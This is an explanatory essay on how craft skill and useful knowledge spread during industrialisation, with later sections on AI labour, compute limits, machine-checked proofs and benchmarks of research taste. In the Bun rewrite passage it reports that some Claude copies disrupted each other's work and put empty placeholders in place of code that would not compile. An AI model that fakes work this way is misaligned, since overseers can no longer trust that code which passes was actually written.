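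The measure still has a weakness. A man who trained as a blacksmith in Lancashire may have called himself a mechanic in 1851 only because the cotton industry had given him that work. Skill also did not help explain where metalworking grew, which depended on coal and on old centres of the trade. Coal may have mattered to textiles indirectly, because cheap heat had supported the metal trades that trained the mechanics. The county evidence is good at explaining why mills spread to some parts of England and not others, but weaker at explaining why industrialisation began in Britain. Kelly and colleagues reject the idea that low wages and high skills simply caused it.

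### Six centuries of millwrights

Mokyr, Sarid and van der Beek (2021), in *The Wheels of Change*, trace one of these skills, millwrighting, back to the Middle Ages. Domesday Book, William the Conqueror's survey of 1086, lists about 5,600 mills, most of which ground grain. The mills needed millwrights, who trained successors, and later generations built water-powered machinery for cloth and iron. Mokyr and colleagues used 1710–1750 records of a tax on apprenticeship contracts to find out where millwrights worked.

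Across 298 districts, each additional Domesday mill per 10,000 people was associated with 0.12 to 0.14 more apprentices to millwrights and similar craftsmen per 10,000 people. Districts averaged just under four such apprentices per 10,000. Each additional apprentice of this kind was associated with about 0.4 more apprentices to cloth merchants. Mokyr and colleagues estimate that these craftsmen account for 30% to 70% of the link between Domesday mills and later industry.

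Fast rivers could explain both the mills and the industry, so the study controls for terrain, rainfall, soil and distance to ports and London. Worsted, a cloth made from combed wool, provides a better test. Worsted makers did not need the water-powered mills that finished ordinary woollen cloth, and before 1750 they did not cluster where the Domesday mills had been. When worsted spinning mechanised after 1750, the industry moved towards those districts. It made little use of the mills themselves, so a plausible reason for the move is access to millwrights.

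The size of the effect is less certain. Mokyr and colleagues divide the numbers of medieval mills and eighteenth-century apprentices by the same estimates of eighteenth-century population. If the estimate for a district is too low, the district appears to have unusually many of both. Their count also includes wheelwrights, who were less skilled. Because the data stop in 1750, Mokyr and colleagues do not claim to explain directly where the Industrial Revolution happened.

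### Carrying the skill abroad

A country without this long tradition could hire people who had learned in a country that had it. Parliament tried to prevent this by making it a crime to recruit skilled artisans for work abroad, a ban that lasted until 1824. It also restricted machinery exports until 1843.

Determined recruiters got round the law. In 1791 Matthew Boulton, James Watt's business partner, asked the engineer John Rennie to lend him a man for nine days. Rennie refused because Danish and American agents had taken some of his best workmen. Samuel Slater, who had trained under Arkwright's partner Jedediah Strutt, sailed for the United States in 1789 and helped to build its first successful water-powered cotton mill. Highly skilled workers earned considerably more in France than in England, a sign of how scarce they were in France.

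Even with British methods, French cotton mills took decades to become productive. *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2020) compares surveys of individual mills from 1806 and the 1840s. French workshops were already making spinning machines from British designs by 1806, but the mills' productivity rose another 82% by 1840, or about 1.8% a year. Most of the gain came from unproductive mills closing and better ones opening. In ironmaking and papermaking, which had used large workshops for centuries, good and bad producers improved together.

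Mill owners had to work out how to arrange machines, carry power to every floor and manage workers who were used to spinning at home. Early French mills varied almost at random in how many floors they had and how square they were, and later ones converged on similar designs. Newer mills did better in the early years, even after allowing for their newer equipment. This suggests that owners weren't mainly learning to run the machines, since that would have favored experienced mills. An entrepreneur in Toulouse hired English engineers despite the ban. They later worked for others nearby, and some opened their own mills.

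The effect of the bans is hard to separate from the difficulty of the work. The bans must have made help more expensive, but French owners would have had to learn to run a factory anyway, and British owners were still learning too. The French evidence is the best sign that the supply of know-how helped determine the pace of industrialisation, because French mills had the machines long before they used them well.

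### Technical books in Japanese

By the mid-nineteenth century, people had written down much of what earlier mill owners had learned by trial and error. An American manual of 1851 covered topics from the dimensions of a cotton mill to the upkeep of each machine. But few people outside Europe and North America could read such books. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein searched library catalogues for *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (2025) and found that 84% of technical books in 1870 were in English, French, German or Italian, while only 71 books were in Arabic.

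At first, Japanese translators lacked words for the new technology, so the government sponsored a large technical dictionary and then paid for translations. By 1890 there were more technical books in Japanese than in any language except English and French. Manufactured goods rose from about 20% of Japan's exports in 1883 to about 60% in 1896.

Many other reforms could have caused this growth, so Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein tested whether growth was fastest in the industries that had most to learn from British technology. They identified these industries by comparing the wording of each industry's manuals with that of British patents. In an industry one standard deviation higher on this measure, exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster and productivity grew 1.2 points faster. The pattern appeared in Japan only after the translations and was absent, on average, in regions without technical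 books in their own languages.

The timing makes this strong evidence that written knowledge sped up Japan's growth. It is weaker evidence that books in the local language were necessary, since only one non-Western country made the change. Books also did not replace experience. The Osaka Spinning Company, which opened in 1883, used British machines, and its engineer, Yamanobe Takeo, had worked in a Lancashire mill.

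### A program rewritten in 11 days

A developer can copy a trained AI model without training it again. If the model can do a skilled job, so can every copy, as soon as there are computers to run it.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI moved Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many common memory errors. Up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude, supervised by one engineer, rewrote the 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year. If each worked 230 days a year, that would be 690 days of skilled human work, compared with 11 for the engineer supervising Claude.

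Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, but anyone can inspect the results. The new version passed all of Bun's existing tests on every platform. It also introduced 19 known bugs, which the team has fixed. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found evidence in his own installation of Anthropic's coding tool that it already runs on the new version.

The copies still had to be organised. Within minutes of starting on the full program, some copies ran commands that interfered with the work of others. Later, copies began putting empty placeholders in place of code that would not compile. Sumner changed the instructions, divided the copies between four separate working folders and had two other copies review each change. Sumner could try a new arrangement by editing a file, while French mill owners, who had faced a similar problem with layout and supervision, had to put up a new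 building.

The task also suited AI unusually well. The old program showed exactly what the new one should do, and tests with over a million checks caught mistakes. A firm that wants a new product or a better sales strategy has no such tests.

### How many workers a data centre can hold

If C is the total computing capacity available and c is the amount that one copy uses, the number of AI workers N is

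N = C/c.

Sumner's project gives a rough value for c. The copies produced 690 million tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. If all 64 had run for the whole 11 days, each would have produced about 11 tokens a second. Suppose that a data centre has 100,000 chips and that each chip can produce 220 tokens a second while also reading the necessary input. Each chip then supports 20 copies. The chip figures are only illustrative, but they show how the number of workers depends on what the computers are doing:

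| Situation | AI workers |
|---|---|
| All chips run copies | 2,000,000 |
| Half the chips train new models instead | 1,000,000 |
| Each copy needs ten times as much computing | 200,000 |
| The owner doubles the number of chips | 4,000,000 |

Craftsmen who train apprentices one at a time, like the shipwrights on the fish-exporting island, can increase their number by only about 10% a year. AI workers can multiply within hours if there are idle chips. Once those chips are in use, the number of AI workers grows only as fast as owners add chips or engineers reduce the computing each copy needs. Better models can also use more computing per task, so the same chips would run fewer copies.

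Running copies also costs money. Sumner puts the cost of the rewrite at around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. If all 64 copies ran throughout, each cost about $230 a day, or a little under $10 an hour. That is cheap for skilled programming, but people will do some other kinds of work for less.

### Labour made in factories

Robin Hanson argues in Overcoming Bias' *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* that growth today has to come mainly from innovation, because extra machines are of little use without people to work with them. Factories can typically double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months. If they could also make substitutes for almost all workers, the economy could expand by building more of everything, and Hanson thinks it could double every month or so.

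A standard formula makes the brake visible. Let output be K^0.4 × L^0.6, where K is capital and L is labour. Ten times as much capital with the same workforce raises output only about 2.5 times. Ten times as much of both raises it tenfold. If machines replace labour completely, output becomes A·K, where A is the yearly output from each unit of capital. The formula for the growth of data-centre equipment then applies to the whole economy, with A in place of the cash return r, and capital grows at the rate

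s·A − d.

Removing the brake would not by itself produce monthly doubling. In a modern economy, capital is worth very roughly three years of output, so A is about one-third. Even if people reinvested everything and nothing wore out, capital would grow by about a third a year and double in roughly two and a half years. For capital to double monthly, A would have to be at least 25 times higher. Cheap machine labour would raise A, because factories could run all night with as many workers as they could use, and investors could favour factories over houses and roads. But a factory that made goods worth its own cost within a month would still buy many of its materials and parts from suppliers, who would have to expand just as fast.

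Hanson's argument is therefore a stronger reason to expect much faster growth than to expect a particular speed. It also depends on the words "almost all". The Bun rewrite supports the argument for programming, where one person could supervise work that would have taken a team a year, but it provides little evidence about manual jobs.

### Electricians, chip plants and know-how inside firms

Data centres need electricians to install their power supply. An American electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, so someone who starts in 2026 will not qualify until about 2030. In January 2026 Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade group, estimated that American construction firms needed to attract about 349,000 additional workers that year, down from 439,000 for 2025. The estimate covers all construction and comes from a model that converts expected building spending into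 jobs. The two figures are evidence of a continuing shortage, but not of AI construction steadily worsening it.

If every data centre needed a fixed number of electricians and the number of electricians grew by 5% a year, construction could grow by only 5% a year, however many AI systems drew up the plans. In practice, builders can offer higher pay to attract electricians from other projects and assemble more of the wiring in factories. In 2025 Google announced funding to help train 100,000 existing electrical workers and 30,000 new apprentices in the United States. Such measures raise this limit over several years.

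Chip plants depend on a smaller group of specialists. In July 2023 the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona plant from 2024 to 2025 because it could not find enough people with the skills to install the equipment. It brought in experienced technicians from Taiwan, much as the Toulouse entrepreneur had hired English engineers, and the plant began volume production in late 2024, before the revised date. So a company with skilled staff elsewhere could overcome the shortage fairly quickly. That would be harder if many companies were building such plants at once and competing for the same people.

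Robots could eventually make manual skill copyable too. Once one robot had learned to connect a cable in a cramped room, its owner could load the same software into every robot of that design. Manufacturers would still have to build each robot. One that started with 10,000 capable robots and doubled the number every six months would have about 10 million after five years. Until robots can do most of this manual work reliably, electricians and technicians will influence how fast computing capacity grows, and hence how many AI workers there can be.

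Copying a model also does not supply knowledge that only a firm's staff have, such as why they run an old machine below its rated speed or which customer always pays late. Before the Bun rewrite, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate the program's usual patterns, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide for the other copies. Like Japan's technical dictionary, the guide had to exist before the main work could begin. In other firms, the knowledge may be scattered among hundreds of employees, some of whom may not want to help train their replacements. But once a firm has written it down, every copy it runs can use it the same day, while a competitor running the same model would have to gather such knowledge from its own employees.

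## Scientific culture and the spread of useful knowledge

A firm can profit from know-how it keeps secret, but outsiders cannot correct it or build on it. Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, argues that growth has continued since the eighteenth century because Europeans learned to share such knowledge. The Nobel Prize organisation (2025) credits him with showing that lasting growth needs a continual flow of "useful knowledge".

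### Knowing why and knowing how

Mokyr divides useful knowledge into two parts. Propositional knowledge concerns how nature behaves, such as the fact that air has weight. Prescriptive knowledge consists of instructions for doing things, such as how to build a pump. Nuvolari (2026), in *Innovation as economic history*, points out that propositional knowledge includes artisans' experience and folk knowledge as well as formal science.

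A technique can work even if nobody knows why. The naval surgeon James Lind recommended citrus fruit against scurvy long before anyone knew of vitamin C. But people who do not understand a technique may spoil it without noticing. In the nineteenth century the British navy replaced lemon juice with lime juice, which contains much less of the vitamin, and scurvy broke out on its Arctic expedition of 1875.

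The two kinds of knowledge can also improve each other. In his Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation*, Mokyr (2025) traces the steam engine to Evangelista Torricelli's discovery of atmospheric pressure in 1643. Otto von Guericke then built a vacuum pump, and by 1707 Denis Papin had a model steam engine. Later, arguments over how well different steam engines performed led Sadi Carnot to the beginnings of thermodynamics. Better instruments also advanced science. Joseph Jackson Lister's microscope lens of 1830 removed the coloured fringes and blur that had made bacteria hard to see.

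A small model, much simpler than Mokyr's account, shows why the connection matters. Let S be the stock of propositional knowledge and T the stock of techniques. Suppose that techniques add a·T to science each year and that science adds b·S to techniques. Both stocks then end up growing at the rate

√(a·b).

In this model, a measures how strongly craftsmen's techniques advance science, and b measures how strongly science improves techniques. If both are 0.02, knowledge grows by 2% a year, and quadrupling either one doubles that rate. If craftsmen learn nothing from scholars, b is zero, so techniques stop improving and science gains only a fixed amount each year. The model leaves out the possibility that discoveries get harder to make.

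Mokyr thinks Britain had unusually strong links between the people who studied nature and the people who made things. Its scholars, engineers and instrument makers met in learned societies, workshops and coffeehouses, while in many other European countries the two groups had less to do with each other.

### The Republic of Letters

From the sixteenth century, scholars across Europe exchanged letters and books in a loose community they called the Republic of Letters. Members published their discoveries, and anyone could dispute their claims. A scholar whose claims survived gained a reputation, which could bring a university post or a place at a ruler's court. This gave people a reason to share ideas they could not easily sell, because a buyer who has heard an idea no longer needs to pay for it.

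Europe's political divisions protected this exchange of ideas because dissenters could find shelter in other states, and those states were connected enough for their ideas to spread. The Inquisition banned Galileo's books in 1633, but a Dutch printer published his next one five years later. Mokyr contrasts this with China, where unpopular thinkers had fewer places to go because they lived under a single empire.

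Mokyr gives particular credit to Francis Bacon, who argued in the early seventeenth century that people should gather knowledge systematically and use it to improve human life. In the eighteenth century this programme grew into what Mokyr calls the Industrial Enlightenment, the movement to apply systematic inquiry to production. Encyclopedias, lectures and learned societies made useful knowledge easier to find.

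The Enlightenment extended from Scotland to Russia, so it better explains why western Europe industrialised than why Britain did so first. Mokyr argues that Britain led because its Enlightenment was more practical and Britons were especially good at improving inventions after the first breakthrough. The economic historian Robert Allen argues instead that high wages and cheap coal made machines profitable in Britain before they were profitable elsewhere. Nuvolari thinks the two accounts may be complementary, although the county evidence on wages and mechanics counts against Allen's.

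### Why better markets and laws cannot keep growth going

In the published text of his lecture, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Is Progress Sustainable?* (2026), Mokyr distinguishes four sources of growth: more capital, more trade, better institutions and better technology. The first three have diminishing returns, which he calls the "curse of concavity". Opening trade between two regions brings large gains at first, but each further fall in transport costs adds less. A country that already has good courts gains little from improving them slightly.

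Let A be what an economy could produce if it made the best possible use of the techniques it knows, and let E be the share of this that it achieves. Output is E × A, so

growth of output ≈ growth of E + growth of A.

Efficiency (E), the share of its potential output that an economy achieves, cannot rise above 1. If bad roads, monopolies and unreliable contracts hold an economy to 60% of its potential, removing them all would raise output by two-thirds. Spread over a century, that is about 0.5% growth a year, after which efficiency could add no more growth. British income per head has risen more than tenfold since the early nineteenth century, which would have been impossible without new techniques.

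Institutions still matter under this argument, because they can also affect how fast A grows. Mokyr lists four conditions that encourage new knowledge: rewards for talented people who challenge accepted views, a competitive market for ideas, freedom to move, and a government that is neither too controlling nor too absent.

Technology may also face diminishing returns. Mokyr cites Eroom's law in his lecture, the observation that drug companies have had to spend more and more on research for each new medicine. His reply to people who think inventors have already picked the low-hanging fruit is that science builds taller ladders. That has been true for two and a half centuries, but he accepts that nobody can be sure it will continue.

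### Did the inventors need science?

Many historians have objected that the main inventions of early industrialisation owed little to science. One of them, Donald Cardwell, wrote that the textile machines used no principles or materials "that would have puzzled Archimedes". The great successes of seventeenth-century science were in astronomy and mechanics, and neither field provided a method for spinning cotton.

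Mokyr largely accepts this about scientific theories, but replies that inventors drew on a wider stock of knowledge and on scientific habits such as measurement and controlled trials. His favourite example is the engineer John Smeaton, who tested scale models of waterwheels under different conditions and could identify the better design without knowing exactly why it was better. James Watt wrote that he and his partner owed much of their success to "the accurate philosophy of the last age", though he also credited the enterprise and wealth of his own age.

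This reply makes the theory impossible to refute by example, because if useful knowledge includes craft skill and folk knowledge, almost any invention depended on it. Mokyr therefore needs evidence that places with better access to knowledge became more inventive. Nuvolari cites Dowey (2017), which counted learned societies, mechanics' institutes and public libraries in English counties and found them to be an important predictor of inventive activity. However, inventiveness may also have led places to found more libraries.

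### Respect for merchants and the habit of improving things

In *Bourgeois Dignity* (2010) and *Bourgeois Equality* (2016), Deirdre McCloskey puts less weight on knowledge and more on respect, arguing that ordinary people began to try out new products and methods in large numbers once society stopped despising them for it. This change in attitude came first in the Netherlands and then in Britain. Some of the evidence comes from changes in language, such as the meaning of "honest". In Shakespeare's time it often meant honourable in an aristocratic sense, but by the eighteenth century it usually meant truthful and reliable, which are virtues in trade.

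It is hard to tell from such evidence whether respect for merchants made them rich or resulted from their wealth. The Dutch honoured merchants long before the British built cotton mills, so respect alone was not enough to bring about industrialization.

Anton Howes, a historian of invention, thinks the crucial change was an attitude that passed from person to person. He studied 1,452 people who introduced innovations in Britain between 1547 and 1851, and found that most had contact with another innovator before they started. In Howes's view, they picked up a habit of looking for things to improve, which they could apply to trades they had never practised. Edmund Cartwright, for example, was a clergyman with no experience of weaving when he designed a power loom in the 1780s.

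If people picked up the habit of inventing from inventors they met, that would explain why innovation spread gradually and across so many unrelated trades. But Howes's sample contains only innovators. Educated people in London or Birmingham often met inventors, and we can't tell how readily the habit spread without knowing how many of those people never invented anything.

### Encyclopedias and the language of progress

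Mara Squicciarini and Nico Voigtländer tested the importance of a knowledgeable elite in *Human Capital and Industrialization* (2015). They used a list of about 7,000 French subscriptions to a cheaper edition of the *Encyclopédie*, a reference work of the French Enlightenment with many articles and plates on crafts and machines. Even this edition cost 384 livres, about a year's pay for a labourer.

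Squicciarini and Voigtländer found that French cities with more subscribers to the Encyclopédie per head grew considerably faster after the middle of the eighteenth century, when French industry began to develop, but not before. Literacy was higher in richer places but did not predict growth. This fits the history of Scandinavia, where most people could read by the late eighteenth century but industry came late. Using a survey of French firms from the 1840s, they also found that firms in places with more subscribers per head were more productive in industries where British inventors had been most active.

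The main doubt about the study is that subscribers were rich, so their wealth rather than their reading may explain the growth. Squicciarini and Voigtländer controlled for the number of local nobles and for purchases of other books, but a city with many subscribers may still have had more ambitious merchants or more money to invest. The subscriptions also date from the late 1770s, after some cities had begun to grow. The study is good evidence that an educated elite accompanied industrial growth, but weaker evidence that the elite's reading caused it.

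*Enlightenment Ideals and Belief in Progress in the Run-up to the Industrial Revolution*, by Ali Almelhem, Murat Iyigun, Austin Kennedy and Jared Rubin, analyzes 173,031 works printed in England between 1500 and 1900. The researchers used a computer to sort the works' vocabulary into topics and measure how much each work dealt with science, religion and political economy. They then measured how often each work used words associated with progress.

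The language of science began to separate from the language of religion in the seventeenth century, and scientific works became more progress-oriented during the Enlightenment. Works about industry were the most progress-oriented, especially those that combined science with political economy. This pattern supports Mokyr's claim that British thinkers took a practical interest in improvement, and it shows that the change began before the cotton mills.

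The study measures words, so we cannot use it to estimate how much a belief in progress added to growth. Authors and book buyers were also a small part of the population. A millwright who never wrote a book could have believed in progress earlier than any of them, or could never have believed in it.

### Publication and secrecy in AI research

In his lecture, Mokyr calls AI a "fabulous" research assistant. Naudé (2026), in *To Infinity and Beyond! Anthropocentric Stories of Innovation and Growth*, criticises the 2025 laureates' theories as too centred on humans. AI now does work well beyond an assistant's. Henry Yuen, a computer scientist, proved in 2016 that the chance of winning many copies of a certain kind of quantum game at once falls as the number of copies grows, but he left open whether it falls exponentially. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes trying the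 problem on GPT-5.5 with little progress, and receiving OpenAI's solution about a month later.

AI researchers once shared their methods much as scholars in the Republic of Letters did. In 2017 a group at Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and Google's competitors built their own systems on it. But OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and how the company had trained it, and OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons. Both reasons are serious, since publishing a method helps rivals and may help people who want to build something dangerous.

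Under secrecy, the feedback between science and technique can continue, but only within one company. A large AI developer with thousands of AI agents might make rapid progress that way. However, its rivals would have to repeat the same experiments, and outsiders could not find its mistakes.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, AI developers can show that a result is correct without asking anyone to trust them. They write the proof in the language of a program such as Lean, which checks that each step follows from the ones before. Readers do not need to know whether a famous professor, an unknown student or an AI system wrote it. A computer can also check a long proof in far less time than a referee, who might take months.

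The proof-checking program Lean cannot check that a theorem means what its author says it means. Suppose someone announces a proof that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by 2, but the theorem in the file allows a difference of up to 246. Lean would accept a valid proof of the weaker theorem, and a careless reader might think it had confirmed the announced result.

A milder version of this problem arose when OpenAI proved the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. Five physicists and mathematicians reviewed the proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's original formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The reviewers wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

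The committee also had to decide when to release the proof. On 3 November Douglas and colleagues were still holding it back while they compared its definitions with the standard ones. On 25 November, after considerable controversy, they released all the remaining material and marked each item as unassessed. They still thought a short delay for checking was useful, but decided that physicists as a whole should set the rule, preferably through a professional society.

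### Credit for earlier human work

Douglas and colleagues also complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction builds on. In the Republic of Letters, credit was the main reward for publishing. Unlike an AI system, the people whose work it uses have careers to advance, and they may publish less if a company can take their ideas without naming them. Citations also help readers check where an argument came from.

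A dispute over a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, raised a further worry that AI companies might train models on unpublished work that researchers enter into their tools. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had put drafts of their work into Codex, an OpenAI tool. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on those sessions. He was told that the model did not look up user data, but got no answer about training. Buckmaster did not accuse anyone, and OpenAI denies that its researchers or AI agents had early access to the work.

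Even an unfounded suspicion of this kind could make researchers more secretive. A developer could reduce that suspicion by keeping records of the training data and letting an independent auditor search them after a dispute. That would not settle every case, because a model may combine hundreds of sources in ways nobody can fully trace.

### Choosing what to study

Scientists also have to judge which questions are worth their time. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can judge AI safety research proposals. Ten researchers scored proposals that a model had written, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident that one was better.

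The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researcher's favourite 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would choose it 77% of the time. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would often score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 was barely better than chance. All the other models tested scored within the range that guessing could produce. Longer reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its low-effort setting.

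A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the models could not search the web. More time might have changed both sets of judgements. But people who must choose among AI-written proposals will often be short of time too. The system behind the test first drafted 80 proposals for each question, which would take one person more than 13 hours to read at ten minutes each.

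AI does much better when the problem is fixed and an experiment gives a clear score. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design a series of experiments on eight AI research tasks while a separate AI agent wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same score, and cost about a thirtieth as much as the average human attempt. The computing estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from slightly more efficient than the expert to more than four times as efficient.

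In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues (2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. The comparison measures agreement with human researchers, so an excellent idea that no human had would count as a failure. Together, the tests suggest that AI can already speed up work on a well-defined problem, but people may still need to choose many of the problems.

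### A culture learned from human text

AI models learn from millions of scientific papers and can describe the norms of science well. Whether they follow those norms also depends on later training, which rewards them for giving users what they ask for. *TASTE* contains an example of this gap between describing norms and following them. Researchers and models were both instructed not to focus on how closely a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but the models still gave this too much weight. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs of proposals that shared one. The sample is small, but one would expect this mistake from a system trained to be a helpful assistant.

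Scholars in the Republic of Letters had reasons to look for mistakes in their rivals' work, so the system did not depend on every scholar being honest or careful. Copies of one AI model are less useful as checks on each other because they can share blind spots. Three independent reviewers who each miss a certain error 20% of the time will all miss it in only 0.8% of cases, but three copies with the same blind spot may all miss it 20% of the time. A research system that relies on AI reviewers would therefore do better with models from different developers, and with experiments or formal proofs that do not depend on a model's judgment.

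AI systems need rules about recording sources, reporting failed experiments and letting others test their results, though they probably do not need honours or university posts to make them share what they find. The improving attitude Howes describes took generations to spread from person to person, whereas a developer can train a new habit into a model and pass it to every copy at once. Choosing the right habits is harder, because researchers can disagree about which work is better. In *TASTE*, researchers' preferences between proposals agreed only 53% of the time before discussion. Discussion raised agreement from 59% to 68% among the judgements they felt strongly confident about, but did not raise it overall.

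## Do institutions cause growth or accompany it?

Mokyr and McCloskey give institutions a smaller role in modern growth than North does. Rich countries mostly have reliable courts and governments that leave private property alone, and most poor countries do not, but this pattern may not settle whether institutions cause growth.

But this correlation does not show that good institutions make countries rich. A rich country can afford better judges and police, and its citizens may expect more of their government. Climate or schooling may improve both institutions and income. The analysts who rate a country's institutions also know how rich it is, which can influence their ratings.

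### How an instrumental variable works

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much fertiliser raises harvests. Comparing farmers who buy a lot of it with other farmers would be misleading, because the heavy buyers may also have better land. But if the government gives out fertiliser vouchers by lottery, winners and losers have equally good land on average. Suppose that, per hectare, the winners use 20 kg more fertiliser and harvest 100 kg more grain. Each extra kilogram of fertiliser then added 5 kg of grain.

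The lottery is an instrumental variable, something that changes the suspected cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. If some winners sold their vouchers and bought better seed, a researcher using this method would mistake the effect of the seed for an effect of fertiliser.

Countries don't get their institutions at random, so it is hard to tell whether institutions cause growth or accompany it. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson argued in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001) that disease made the assignment roughly random in the places Europeans colonised. They shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, largely for this line of work.

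### From settlers' deaths to present incomes

"The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development" starts from the claim that malaria and yellow fever discouraged Europeans from settling where newcomers were likely to die. In the first year of the Sierra Leone Company, 1792–93, 72% of its European settlers died. A British committee rejected a site on the Gambia River for a convict settlement because it expected too many convicts to die there, and the government sent them to Australia instead.

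Europeans who settled in large numbers demanded the rights they knew from home. Australian settlers, many of them former convicts, pressed for jury trials and elected representatives. Where few Europeans settled, colonial governments mostly built states to extract wealth. In the Belgian Congo, taxes on Africans approached 60% of their income in the 1920s and 1930s.

These arrangements often outlived colonial rule. Guatemala, for example, kept forced labour until 1945. New rulers who inherited a system for extracting wealth could use it themselves and had little reason to dismantle it. In the last step of the argument, people in such countries invest less because they expect to lose what they build, so incomes stay low.

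Acemoglu and colleagues measured present institutions with a risk consultancy's 0-to-10 rating of how safe foreign investments were from government seizure, averaged over 1985 to 1995. Their mortality rates came mostly from the historian Philip Curtin's research on soldiers, with some from records of bishops. The rates range from 8.55 deaths a year per thousand men in Australia to 2,940 in Mali. A rate can exceed 1,000 because it is calculated as if a new soldier replaced each one who died.

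The study covers 64 former colonies and uses two equations:

log y = μ + αR + X′γ + ε

R = ζ + β log M + X′δ + v

Here y is income per head in 1995, R is the property rating, M is settler mortality and X stands for other characteristics, such as distance from the equator. μ and ζ are constants, and ε and v stand for everything the equations leave out. The aim is to estimate α, the effect of institutions on income. An ordinary regression estimates the first equation directly, so its estimate of α also reflects the other reasons why income and institutions are correlated. Acemoglu and colleagues instead used the second equation to predict each country's rating from settler mortality, then put the predicted rating into the first.

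Without other characteristics in the equations, the calculation is the same division as in the fertiliser example. In his *Nobel Lecture*, Acemoglu (2025) repeats the analysis with recent incomes and a World Bank index of the rule of law. When the logarithm of settler mortality is one unit higher, the index is 0.41 lower and the logarithm of income is 0.61 lower. Dividing 0.61 by 0.41 gives an effect of about 1.5 on the logarithm of income for each point on the index.

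In the 2001 study, the ordinary estimate of α was 0.52 and the instrumented one was 0.94. Nigeria had a rating of about 5.6 and Chile about 7.8, a gap of 2.2 points. Because income is in logarithms, the estimate implies that this gap should make Chile e^(0.94 × 2.2) times as rich, or nearly eight times. Chile was actually about twelve and a half times as rich. Other versions of the calculation give quite different answers:

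| Estimate | α | Income ratio implied by a 2.2-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression, all 64 countries | 0.52 | 3.1 |
| Instrumented, all 64 countries | 0.94 | 7.9 |
| Instrumented, without the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand | 1.28 | 16.7 |
| Instrumented, without African countries | 0.58 | 3.6 |
| Instrumented, allowing for malaria today | 0.69 | 4.6 |

Even the main estimate has a wide margin of error. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.63 to 1.25, which for Nigeria and Chile means a ratio between 4 and 16. Among African countries alone, the estimated effect is no longer statistically significant.

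The instrument raised the estimate, which is surprising. If countries had good institutions mainly because they were rich, the ordinary estimate would be too high and the instrument should have lowered it. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that the rating is a crude measure of institutions, and random errors in it weaken the ordinary correlation. That is plausible, but the instrumented estimate would be too high if the conditions that killed settlers also reduce incomes today in ways unrelated to institutions.

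Disease is the obvious possible explanation. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that malaria and yellow fever were far less dangerous to adults who had grown up with them. In Bengal and Madras, local troops in the British army died at rates of 11 and 13 per thousand a year, slightly below the rate for British troops in Britain, while British troops there died at rates between 70 and 170. Because yellow fever has largely disappeared, they also checked the result by replacing settler mortality with a record of where the disease had once occurred, and got an estimate of 0.91. These checks make disease less likely to explain the whole result, but they do not rule out other differences between places where Europeans settled and places where they did not.

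### Nineteen bishops and a French expedition

The economist David Albouy (2012) challenged the mortality figures in a comment also titled *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*. He found that only 28 of the 64 countries had a rate from within their own borders. For the rest, Acemoglu and colleagues had used figures from places they judged to have similar diseases.

Some of these choices are hard to defend. Acemoglu and colleagues used three different rates from French campaigns in western Mali as the figures for Mali, for Niger and for a group of five countries that includes Angola and Uganda. The rate for Mali, 2,940, comes from a yellow fever epidemic that killed 49% of an expedition in two months. They multiplied that loss by six to get a yearly figure. Curtin had warned that the true yearly loss would have been about the same as the two-month loss, because survivors become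 immune.

The mortality rates for 16 Latin American countries are based on the deaths of 19 bishops. Acemoglu and colleagues multiplied the bishops' death rates by 4.25 to match the losses of French soldiers fighting in Mexico in 1862–63. The United States rate comes from soldiers living in barracks in a fairly peaceful period. Soldiers on campaign had worse water, food and shelter, so they died of disease much more often. Albouy found that Acemoglu and colleagues used campaign rates more often for poor countries with insecure property, which makes the link between mortality and institutions look stronger than it was.

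When Albouy allowed for these differences and dropped the 36 borrowed rates, the link between mortality and institutions almost disappeared. Without that link, mortality is of little use as an instrument, because the method divides its effect on income by its effect on institutions. If the effect on institutions may be close to zero, the result could be almost anything. Many of Albouy's corrected confidence intervals were infinitely wide.

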